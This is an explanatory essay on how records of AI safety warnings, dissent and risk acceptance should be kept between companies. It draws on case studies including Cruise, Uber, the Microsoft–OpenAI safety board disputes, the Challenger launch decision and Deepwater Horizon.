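# Recording Safety Warnings, Dissent and Risk Acceptance Between AI Companies and Their Partners

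## What a record must prove after an AI incident

An AI system usually reaches the public through several companies. One company trains the model, another builds it into a product, a cloud provider supplies the computers, and outside testers may examine the system before release. If the system then harms someone, these companies may disagree about who foresaw the harm, who passed on a warning and who chose to go ahead, as happened with Microsoft's use of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine. Courts, regulators and the companies use records to try to settle such disagreements. The international standard *Information and documentation — Records management* (ISO, 2016) defines a record as information that a person or organisation creates, receives and keeps as evidence and as an asset, in doing business or in meeting a legal duty. Emails, test reports, chat messages and computer logs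 can all be records.

Discovery, which English courts call disclosure, is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. It covers casual messages as well as formal reports, except those protected by privilege, a legal right to withhold certain communications, such as requests for legal advice. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) expect "countless court fights" over AI, with "a historic paper trail to tap".

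### The questions after an incident

Investigators want to know who knew about the danger, what they knew, whom they told and when, what reply they got, and who decided to proceed. Some of these questions are much easier to answer from documents than others.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company in which General Motors (GM) had a stake. The Cruise car hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Regulators later accused Cruise of failing to tell them about the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for both companies, collecting more than 205,000 documents and interviewing 88 current or former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with the California Public Utilities Commission.

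It was much easier to establish what Cruise knew about the dragging than what it told regulators. Engineers had described it in the company's Slack chat from 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, and more than 100 employees knew of it before that day's meetings with regulators. Staff said they had played the full video, over a poor internet connection, but a forensic review could not determine which video the state's Department of Motor Vehicles saw. Access logs showed which employees had opened the incident database, but not whether they had looked at the photographs from the scene.

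Jose Alvarado, a Cruise manager, and Ashlyn Kong, an analyst at the Commission, disagree about what was said in a phone call on 3 October. Nobody disputes that Alvarado texted Kong at 12:46 a.m. that day to report an incident, or that Kong replied at 7:55 a.m. Alvarado called at about 12:30 p.m. and recalls offering to show the video, but Kong declared under oath that Alvarado made no such offer. The investigators reasonably found some support for Alvarado in two Cruise exchanges, of 10 and 24 October, both of which predate the Commission's formal complaint. But Cruise staff wrote them to each other at least a week after the call, and the investigators did not interview Kong. A short message to Kong that afternoon, recording what was discussed, would probably have settled the dispute.

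Sometimes a warning was clearly delivered, but no answer to it can be found. On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving unit, sent an 890-word email to seven executives and lawyers. He wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and that the backup drivers lacked proper training (Efrati, 2018, *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*). Five days later one of the cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. According to Futurism's *Whistleblower*, people at the company said that nobody had answered the email, and Miller had left three days after sending it. Uber said that the email's contents also went into an internal safety review (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*), but the sources who described such a discussion placed it after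 the death. It is therefore unclear whether anyone considered Miller's points in the five days before the crash, when doing so could have helped.

Disputes over who decided to proceed tend to be the most bitter. In January 2026, Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors* described internal documents that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained through discovery. They indicated that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to chatbot companions after safety staff warned that the companions could engage in sexual interactions. Meta did not call the documents forgeries, but its spokesman, quoted in The Western Journal, accused the state of "cherry-picking documents", meaning that it had left others out.

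Companies cannot count on having the three months that Quinn Emanuel took to reconstruct all this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the reporting deadlines in newer laws. The EU AI Act allows ten days after a death and two after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 allows fifteen days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company that has to report within ten days will mostly rely on records it already has.

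### An invented example

Suppose a developer supplies a model to a company that runs triage for hospitals, sorting arriving patients by urgency. One patient in 20 is an emergency, and the two companies have agreed that the model may miss at most 1% of emergencies. They plan to launch on 10 March. On 3 March a tester objects because the model misses 4% of emergencies.

Among 10,000 patients there will be 500 emergencies. The agreed limit of 1% allows a model to miss 5 of them, and this model misses 20, which is 4%. Someone could truthfully write that the model wrongly sends away 0.2% of patients, because those 20 are 0.2% of all 10,000. A hurried reader who remembered the 1% limit would then think the model had passed. A record of the objection needs to state whether each percentage is of emergencies or of all patients.

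### Warning, dissent, assurance and risk acceptance

People involved in a launch do four things that matter afterwards.

A *warning* is notice that a system may cause a stated harm. The person giving it need not oppose the launch. *Dissent* is disagreement with a decision, put on record so that others cannot later count the dissenter as a supporter. A dissent should contain an *objection*, which is an identifiable person or organisation's stated reason for not deploying a system as planned. A warning may contain one too. An *assurance* is a statement, on which another party may rely, that a system is safe enough for a given use. In a *risk acceptance*, a named person with authority decides to go ahead despite a stated remaining risk.

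These acts have different consequences. Someone who has received a warning can no longer claim ignorance. An assurance can be held against the person who gave it, and a risk acceptance identifies who made the decision. But the wording often does not show which act the writer meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat. The philosopher J. L. Austin called this part of communication "force", and the meaning of the words alone does not determine it.

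Suppose the tester had written only: "Miss rate on emergencies is 4%, against the agreed 1%. Nurses still check every patient. Launch is on the 10th." If a patient later dies, this email can plausibly be read in four ways. The family's lawyer reads it as a warning, because it gave the recipient the miss rate. The tester, criticized for not stopping the launch, calls it dissent, arguing that there was no other reason to mention the agreed limit. The recipient points to the sentence about nurses and says the tester was offering an assurance. A manager looking for someone else to blame calls it a risk acceptance, because the tester knew the miss rate and still treated the launch date as settled in the last line.

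Facts outside the text can rule out some readings of the tester's email. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that certain acts fail unless the speaker has the authority for them, so a passer-by cannot name a ship. If the tester had no power to approve the launch, the email could not have been a risk acceptance, whatever its last line suggests. Other acts fail unless the other side responds suitably, as a bet does when nobody takes it. Similarly, a developer probably cannot make the triage company the bearer of a risk just by saying so in writing. Withdrawing a claim does not change the fact that the speaker once made it. If the tester drops the objection on 8 March after a retest, the withdrawal needs its own dated record, and the old record should stay as it was.

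Most of the ambiguity would disappear if the tester said outright that they were objecting: "I object to the launch on 10 March. The model misses 4% of emergencies and we agreed on a limit of 1%. Please tell me who will decide whether to go ahead."

### Who holds which part of the record

The *developer* is the company that builds the model, and the *deployer* is the company that uses it in a product or service. A *partner* is any outside organisation that takes part in a deployment or its testing, such as a deployer, a cloud provider, an evaluator or a government customer. In the example, the developer would have the training history and the model's version numbers. The triage company would have its own settings, the nurses' corrections and the minutes of the launch meeting. Any outside evaluator would have the test protocol, and only the hospital would know what happened to the patients.

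Several things keep these parts separate. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" for how little companies see of the supply chain beyond the partners they have contracts with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that suppliers also keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk. Ownership also keeps the parts separate. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) observes that different participants hold rights in different layers of a system, from the computing hardware to the records of the system's conduct.

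The party blamed for an AI incident may have little of the evidence. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes this problem in automated hiring. Employers are liable for discriminatory screening, yet often cannot see the training data or inner workings of the software they bought. Each party can then claim that it complied with the law, even though the combined system discriminates.

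Two kinds of record are especially easy to lose between companies: the exact version of the system, and the information an AI agent (a system that takes actions by itself) had when it acted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says incident reports should state the version, and both developers and deployers should keep change logs, so that investigators can check whether a recent update caused the trouble. If the developer updated the triage model on 5 March, the tester's 4% figure describes a version that is no longer running. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that manipulated context may exist only briefly and be gone once the incident is over.

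Automatic logs would not be enough even if the companies pooled them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also want investigators to have organisational records, including documented safeguards, registers of the risks a company has taken on, and the routes staff use to seek approval or escalate a concern. In the triage case, these records would be spread across at least two companies.

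### Properties of a good record

A genuine record can still lack what is needed to settle a dispute. Most disputes involve at least one of six properties.

| Property | Dispute it settles in the triage example |
|---|---|
| Known author | Who objected, and did that person speak for a company? |
| Reliable date | Did the objection come before the launch on 10 March? |
| Unaltered text | Did the original give 4%, or did someone change the figure? |
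| Proof of receipt | Did the objection reach the other company? |
| Recorded response | Did the recipient consider the objection or overlook it? |
| Completeness | Do other documents change the meaning of this one? |

Much of the law on these points is older than today's AI industry. The *Model Law on Electronic Commerce* (1996), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), is a template that countries can adopt into their own law. UNCITRAL (2026) is now consolidating it with later texts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic Records Management* (2009) binds only US federal agencies. Both the Model Law and the US regulations are still useful as lists of what can go wrong.

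The UNCITRAL text treats a message as the sender's own if it was sent by someone authorized to act for the sender or by a system the sender had programmed to operate automatically. An automatic alert from the developer's monitoring software would therefore count as the developer's warning, even if no employee saw it. The US rules require an agency to keep the full names of everyone on any distribution list, because years later no one could tell from the list's name alone who was on it.

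UNCITRAL distinguishes a message's dispatch, when it enters a system outside the sender's control, from its receipt. If the recipient has designated a system for such messages, receipt occurs when the message enters that system. If the message goes to another of the recipient's systems, receipt occurs only when the recipient retrieves it. Suppose the contract names a safety mailbox, but the tester sends an objection to a project manager's personal inbox on 3 March. The manager is on leave and doesn't open it until 11 March, the day after launch. Under this rule, the triage company received the objection on 11 March. Companies can agree on different rules, and it seems wise to do so before anyone needs to object.

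A record has integrity if its information has remained "complete and unaltered", apart from endorsements and the changes that normally come with sending, storing and displaying it. A shared document that displays only its latest version would probably fail this test. The date of a record also protects its author. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI has sued, and in a case like that it matters a great deal whether the written concern came before the dismissal.

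An *acknowledgement of receipt* is the recipient's dated confirmation that a notice arrived, and it does not imply agreement. Under the UNCITRAL rules, an automated reply can be enough. An acknowledgement creates a presumption that the message arrived, but not that the text received matches the text sent. If the sender makes the message conditional on an acknowledgement, it legally counts as never sent until the acknowledgement arrives, so a recipient could keep a warning from taking effect by not replying. The tester should therefore request an acknowledgement without making the objection conditional on it.

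The open question about Miller's email at Uber is what the recipients did with it, so proof that it arrived would not have helped much. A useful response states what the recipient decided, who decided it and why. The triage company might postpone the launch, have the model fixed, or go ahead with a named executive accepting the risk. It might also dispute the 4% figure, and that dispute is just as important to record.

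Completeness is the hardest of the six to achieve, partly because it applies at two levels. A single message can lack what a reader needs to judge it. The tester's 4% could be one miss among 25 emergencies or 20 among 500. A model with a true miss rate of 1%, the limit, would miss at least one of 25 about 22% of the time, but it would almost never miss 20 of 500. The attachment with the test counts is therefore part of the objection. The US rules require agencies to keep attachments that are integral to an email.

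The collected messages can also have gaps. Smith (2024) noticed one in the Cruise investigation. Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length, but it contains nothing about GM's internal discussions and almost nothing about what passed between the two companies. The firm attributed this to Cruise operating largely independently of GM. That may well be right, but readers can't check it with only Cruise's half of the correspondence.

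## Disputed warnings between AI companies and their partners

Outsiders know even less about the communications between OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft than about those between Cruise and GM. An independent investigation into the brief dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 might have covered some of the exchanges with Microsoft, but according to Tech Brew it produced no written report. The remaining evidence consists of a company document, sworn testimony from a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026, and press stories that rely heavily on unnamed sources. Some of the best-known claims are second-hand, so the source of each fact matters.

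### The joint safety board

In a policy paper for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran with OpenAI. A model that crossed a capability threshold agreed by the two companies was due for review before its first release or its use in a product. The companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had since used them to review several models, including GPT-4. For each review, staff prepared "detailed artefacts" recording how the companies had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then did a second review alone of the model inside the finished product, where it could add further safeguards and test whether they worked.

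This is a company's description of its own procedure to a government, which is good evidence that the procedure existed but weaker evidence that everyone followed it. The passage on the board includes neither a date for the GPT-4 review nor an explanation of what happened if the two companies disagreed. It does show that there should be a file on GPT-4, and probably two, because Microsoft's product review would have left papers that OpenAI may never have seen.

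### The warning about Bing

Early in 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released itself. That June, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing. According to Business Standard's summary of the story, *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, OpenAI had pointed to the risks of building a search chatbot on an unreleased model and to inconsistencies in the model. An agency version carried by Lokmat Times attributes at least some of the Journal's details to unnamed "people familiar with the matter".

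Microsoft's paper describes the same launch in more reassuring terms. It reports that Microsoft and OpenAI did extensive adversarial testing of the model, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, followed by numerous rounds of testing on the chatbot before a limited preview. Microsoft released the product in stages and capped the number of exchanges in a session to keep long conversations from drifting. Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw later told The New York Times, in a story republished by the NZ Herald, that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the technology before this release.

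Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft could have heard a warning, run its tests and gone ahead. But if OpenAI objected to the launch, it is odd that the review body it shared with Microsoft approved it. Perhaps some people at OpenAI disagreed with the colleagues who represented them, or the warning came early and later testing answered it. "Warned" may also be a reporter's word for something milder, such as an engineer remarking on a call that the model needed more training. That would have alerted Microsoft to a risk, but it would not have been OpenAI's objection to the launch.

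The warning itself would settle most of this if it was written down with a date, sender and recipient, but no such message is publicly known. The decision that came out of the review, with any conditions or dissents attached, would also help. Based on Microsoft's description of its process, some record of that review very probably exists, but it is not public either.

### The test in India

The Bing launch at least had an approval that Microsoft could point to. A smaller test in India, in 2022, did not.

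Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and resigned in 2024, gave the first detailed public account. In June of that year, he told The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested in India a new version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4. He said he had been told that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. The board learned of the test from a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users and, by his account, then did nothing to stop a wider release.

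Kokotajlo had not seen the approval file, and he made clear that he was passing on what colleagues had told him and what some of them believed. Shaw firmly denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", which did not address India.

Microsoft's denial was effective at first. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* told readers hoping for jaw-dropping allegations that they would probably be disappointed. It noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was about this test, and that Microsoft denied it. That was a fair reading at the time, because an outsider had to choose between a former employee with second-hand information and a company that could check which model it had used.

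Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the test in The New Yorker in April 2026, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays their finding that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without going through the joint board. Microsoft had by then confirmed the test, which it had earlier denied. Shaw may not have known the facts when he spoke, but Kokotajlo's second-hand account was closer to the truth than the company's official one.

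The New Yorker reported that Microsoft went ahead with the test against OpenAI's advice. Kokotajlo's account did not mention this advice, which is hard to reconcile with the safety board learning of the test only when Bing started acting strangely. If both accounts are right, someone at OpenAI knew of the plan in advance and advised against it, but the advice never reached the board responsible for deciding. That would be a failure inside OpenAI as well as a breach by Microsoft.

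It is also unclear what the rules required in 2022. Microsoft's paper, written a year later, describes review before a model's "first release or downstream deployment". A test on members of the public looks like deployment, but a company in a hurry might argue that a small trial in one country provides evidence for the review and can therefore come before it. The triage company in the earlier example could make the same argument about trying its model on a single ward.

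Three documents bear on this dispute:

- A log of which model version served Indian users would have shown at once that Shaw's denial was wrong. Microsoft presumably had one, since it was later able to confirm the test.
- The board's rules as they stood in 2022 would show whether a limited test needed approval. The companies evidently had some rules by then, but the version in force is not public.
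- OpenAI's advice against the test, if anyone wrote it down, would show who knew and whom they told. It is not publicly known whether a written version exists.

### Toner's request for the approvals

OpenAI's board of directors was separate from the joint safety board that reviewed models, and the directors depended on Altman to tell them what the safety board had approved. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes part of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy researcher, later learned that it had approved only one.

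According to The New Yorker, Toner asked for documentation of the approvals, and the documents did not support what Altman had told the directors. This is a rare case in which someone checked an assurance against the records before the product reached the public. The directors could do this with a list of decisions, because they only needed to know whether the responsible body had approved an enhancement, not whether it was safe.

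In Hagey's account, Altman also failed to tell the directors about the India test. So they received an overstated account of the approvals and apparently weren't told about a deployment that had gone ahead without approval.

Hagey relied on insiders. The New Yorker also had internal memos, but these came from people with strong views about Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) names two of the staff who compiled them: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Dario Amodei. Both later left to found their own AI companies. The memos may still be accurate, but the safety board's own list of decisions would be much better evidence. If Toner received what she asked for, such a document exists. The public has only descriptions of it, and cannot tell whether Altman misreported a decision, misunderstood one, or said something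 had been approved because he expected it to be approved soon.

The directors' later testimony helps a little with that question. In a video deposition reported by Daily Journal, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to the board not being told about things. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Elon Musk was the plaintiff, and Zilis works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman. Still, both say the board was not told about the launch beforehand, a claim that many people could have contradicted.

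If the directors did not hear even about ChatGPT, it is easy to believe that nobody told them about the India test. But their not hearing about it is then weaker evidence that Altman was hiding that test in particular, since he seems to have told them little about anything. The misreported approvals are more serious because he did tell the directors about those, and what he told them was wrong according to both published accounts. Toner told an interviewer in 2024 that all four directors who fired Altman had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2024) asked for comment.

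### Did the legal department exempt a model?

The trial's most direct evidence about safety review came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. According to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no".

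Murati testified under oath about a conversation she had taken part in, so her account is much better evidence than the early reports about India. It is strongest on what Altman told her. It is weaker on whether the lawyers had in fact cleared the model, because there she was stating a belief about something that happened between other people.

Her other testimony makes it harder to dismiss her as an enemy of Altman. She had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, though she now runs a competing AI company and so has some interest in the outcome. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports that her complaint was about "Sam creating chaos" and not about safety. She said Altman told different people different things, and the supposed exemption was an example. She did not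 present it as proof that OpenAI had released a dangerous model.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, who led the questioning, went further. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was assuming that Molo would prove the facts (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His answer is an opinion about how a board should respond, not evidence of whether OpenAI skipped the review.

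Sutskever's evidence is secondhand, which weakens it. In 2023 he sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive and lawyer, thought about the safety board. At a deposition on 1 October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked Sutskever how he knew. He said he had heard it from Murati, had never spoken to Kwon about it, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He also said he had once thought he knew whether Altman supported a review, but had realized in hindsight that he did not.

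Two senior witnesses, Murati and Sutskever, told a similar story, but only Murati was a source for it. The directors who read Sutskever's memo could easily have mistaken it for independent confirmation of Murati's complaint, partly because the concerns had reached them so indirectly. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which also draws on Hagey, Sutskever had first telephoned Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati, without setting out his own worries.

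Eddy's questions are the closest thing to a specific reply from OpenAI on this point. Eddy suggested that the memo's author had not checked its claims, and Sutskever largely conceded this. The questions did not show that the legal department had cleared the model or that it had been through review.

A short email from Kwon saying whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go to the safety board, and why, would have settled the first point. Something close to that may survive, because Sutskever's memo included screenshots from Murati in the section about Kwon. The safety board's record for GPT-4 Turbo would settle whether a review took place, but it is not public. It is a little surprising that a trial with so much argument about the model did not make the answer widely known.

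Conflicting reports of Murati's words show why it helps to have the original. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* says she recalled that *Musk* was "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. Khaleej Times and Slashdot both name Altman, and the sentence Slashdot quotes includes his first name, so Bloomberg Government probably made a mistake. In this case, anyone with access to the video can check.

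### What the verdict left open

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, had sued OpenAI, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. He claimed they had betrayed OpenAI's purpose as a nonprofit. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was suing because he had failed to get control of it.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing, the statute of limitations. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Because Musk had sued too late, the court did not decide whether Altman had described the safety approvals accurately.

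A timely lawsuit might not have produced one either. Musk's claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and a jury could have decided both without determining which models the safety board had approved. The safety evidence was used largely as evidence of character. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers cited the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility during his cross-examination.

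Some of the safety testimony was too general to show whether any particular approval was handled properly. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for more powerful AI, testified that the company had shifted its focus from research towards products and had dissolved her team in 2024. Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted to remove Altman, spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Witnesses' impressions of the company's culture are poor evidence of whether a given model went to the safety board on a given date, though readers who already suspect that OpenAI cut corners will find support in them.

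### Anthropic's question to Palantir

People disagree about whether warnings and approvals existed in OpenAI's case. Early in 2026, Anthropic had a dispute over whether it had objected to something or only asked about it.

The US military was using Claude through Palantir, a software contractor. In January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the Pentagon, an Anthropic executive later asked someone at Palantir, in a way that implied disapproval, whether the operation had involved Claude. Anthropic denied expressing concerns to any partner and said its discussions with them had been limited to routine technical matters.

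Much here depends on the wording. "Was Claude used in the raid?" could come from an account manager checking that the software had worked, or from a policy team checking whether a customer had broken the terms of use. A listener at Palantir, whose business depends on the Pentagon, might reasonably take either as the start of an objection. That interpretation could then have become part of what Palantir reported to the Pentagon.

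The relevant records are the question itself, or a note that a participant made that day, together with whatever Palantir then passed on to the Pentagon. Neither side published any of these with its account. Even an exact transcript might leave the tone open to argument, so it would have helped if the sender had added a sentence saying why they were asking and whether Anthropic objected to the use.

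## Accident inquiries into warnings between contractors and clients

Palantir and Anthropic could keep their exchange private, but companies usually cannot do so after a fatal accident, because investigators collect the faxes and emails and question the people who wrote them. The inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 and the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010 each reconstructed, almost hour by hour, what happened to a contractor's warning to its client. A NASA investigation published in 2026 covers a flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule in which the astronauts came home safely but NASA's handling drew harsh criticism.

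### Thiokol reverses its advice

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, a primary seal and a secondary one behind it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the previous day's argument about the O-rings.

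That afternoon, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the launch site in Florida would freeze overnight. On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown soot past a primary seal. *Telecon Meeting*, an account by Boisjoly, one of the engineers, gives the forecast O-ring temperature for this launch as 27 to 29°F (about −2°C).

Thiokol first raised the problem in a telephone call at 5:45 p.m. with managers from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters. Judson Lovingood understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, who was also on the call, thought Thiokol was only raising questions.

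There was no such confusion in the second call, at 8:45 p.m., because Thiokol had faxed its charts. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programs, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. At that point the objection was effective, because it was in writing, it gave a reason and a limit, and a senior engineer at the client had said he would abide by it.

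NASA's managers then challenged the evidence, pointing out that soot had also got past a primary seal on a flight with O-rings at 75°F, so cold was not obviously to blame. Roger Boisjoly answered that the soot from the cold flight was blacker and covered a wider arc, but when the managers asked for numbers, he had none beyond those on the charts. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. Lund later testified that Marshall had always made contractors prove they were ready to fly, but this time Thiokol found itself trying to prove that it wasn't.

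Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. Thiokol took about thirty, and nobody at NASA heard the discussion. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, and Thompson used a sketch of the joint. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, then agreed to recommend the launch.

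Witnesses disagreed about why the discussion took place. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, at first told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol "was directed to reassess all the data". Mulloy denied this, and McDonald later testified that he couldn't recall whether NASA had asked or Thiokol had volunteered.

### The fax

When Thiokol came back on the line, Kilminster read out reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up. Hardy asked Thiokol to put its recommendation in writing.

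Much of the fax Kilminster signed reads like an argument for delaying the launch. He wrote that the O-rings would be 20°F colder than on the coldest earlier flight, that they would be harder and slower to seat, and that more gas might get past the primary seal. He then stated that the seal could tolerate three times the erosion seen on that earlier flight, that the secondary seal would work if the primary did not, and that this flight would not be significantly different. Boisjoly counted twelve statements in the fax and thought seven of them supported not launching. The fax does not mention the 53°F limit, Thiokol's recommendation from earlier that evening, or the engineers who still disagreed.

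Thiokol's executives had a reason for changing their minds. Mason testified that they had looked at tests in which an O-ring still sealed with a cut 0.125 inches deep. The factor of three comes from comparing that cut with the worst erosion on the cold flight, which was 0.038 inches. But the engineers were mainly worried that a cold, stiff ring would not move into place in time, and tests of how much damage a ring could survive once in place did not address that. If Kilminster had written the engineers' reason beside his reply, the mismatch would have been much easier to see.

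McDonald had expected to sign for Thiokol at the launch site, but he told Mulloy that he wouldn't, so Kilminster signed in Utah instead. Kilminster usually signed Thiokol's flight readiness papers, so a reader of the fax had no reason to suspect that a colleague had refused. The evidence for the refusal is McDonald's testimony and the notes he gave the Rogers Commission, which he dated 13 February, more than two weeks after the accident.

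Boisjoly recorded his dissent in his own notebook that night. He wrote, "I sincerely hope that this launch does not result in a catastrophe", and added that he disagreed with some of Kilminster's statements. The entry is good evidence of what he thought before the launch, but it could not affect the decision because it was in his own notebook.

### What the launch officials never heard

The two officials above Reinartz in the launch approval chain were Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, and Jesse Moore, who headed space flight at NASA. At around 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ice on the launch pad and the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in heavy seas, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy said this was because Thiokol and Marshall had resolved the matter at their own level and the launch would not break any launch rule.

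McDonald thought Aldrich had been told about the O-rings. After the teleconference, McDonald had given the Marshall managers three reasons to postpone the launch: the O-rings, the seas and the ice. According to his testimony to the Rogers Commission, they replied that they would pass his concerns on "in an advisory capacity". He then left to wait for Kilminster's fax. When he came back, the call to Aldrich was under way, and he assumed he had missed the part about the O-rings. Because he had given the warning orally, as one of three items, he had no easy way to check which items had been passed on.

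At about 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to William Lucas, the director of Marshall, who was not in the launch chain. Lucas learned that some people at Thiokol had initially advised against launching below 53°F. He also saw the signed fax and considered the question settled. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Thomas was sure they would not have launched if they had known. Hardy's promise also suggests that NASA took a plain "no" from a contractor seriously, and it is better evidence than Thomas's testimony because Hardy made it before the launch rather than in hindsight.

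Another contractor's concern did reach Aldrich, but he did not take it as an objection to the launch. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that ice from the launch tower might damage it. Rocco Petrone, the Rockwell division's president, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered the launch unsafe. One of them, Robert Glaysher, testified that he told the 9 a.m. meeting, "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly." Aldrich took this to mean that Rockwell saw a small extra risk and was not asking him to stop. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, though it also questioned NASA's decision to launch with so much ice on the pad. The ice did not cause the accident.

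### Halliburton's warnings to BP

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers and causing the largest oil spill in US history. BP had hired Transocean to run the rig and Halliburton to cement the well. The cement failed to keep oil and gas out of the well. In a 2011 report, the chief counsel of the National Oil Spill Commission could not establish exactly why the cement failed.

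BP and Halliburton have argued most about centralizers, devices that hold a well's steel casing in the middle of the hole. If the casing sits to one side, cement may flow past pockets of drilling mud without pushing them out, leaving channels that gas can later travel through.

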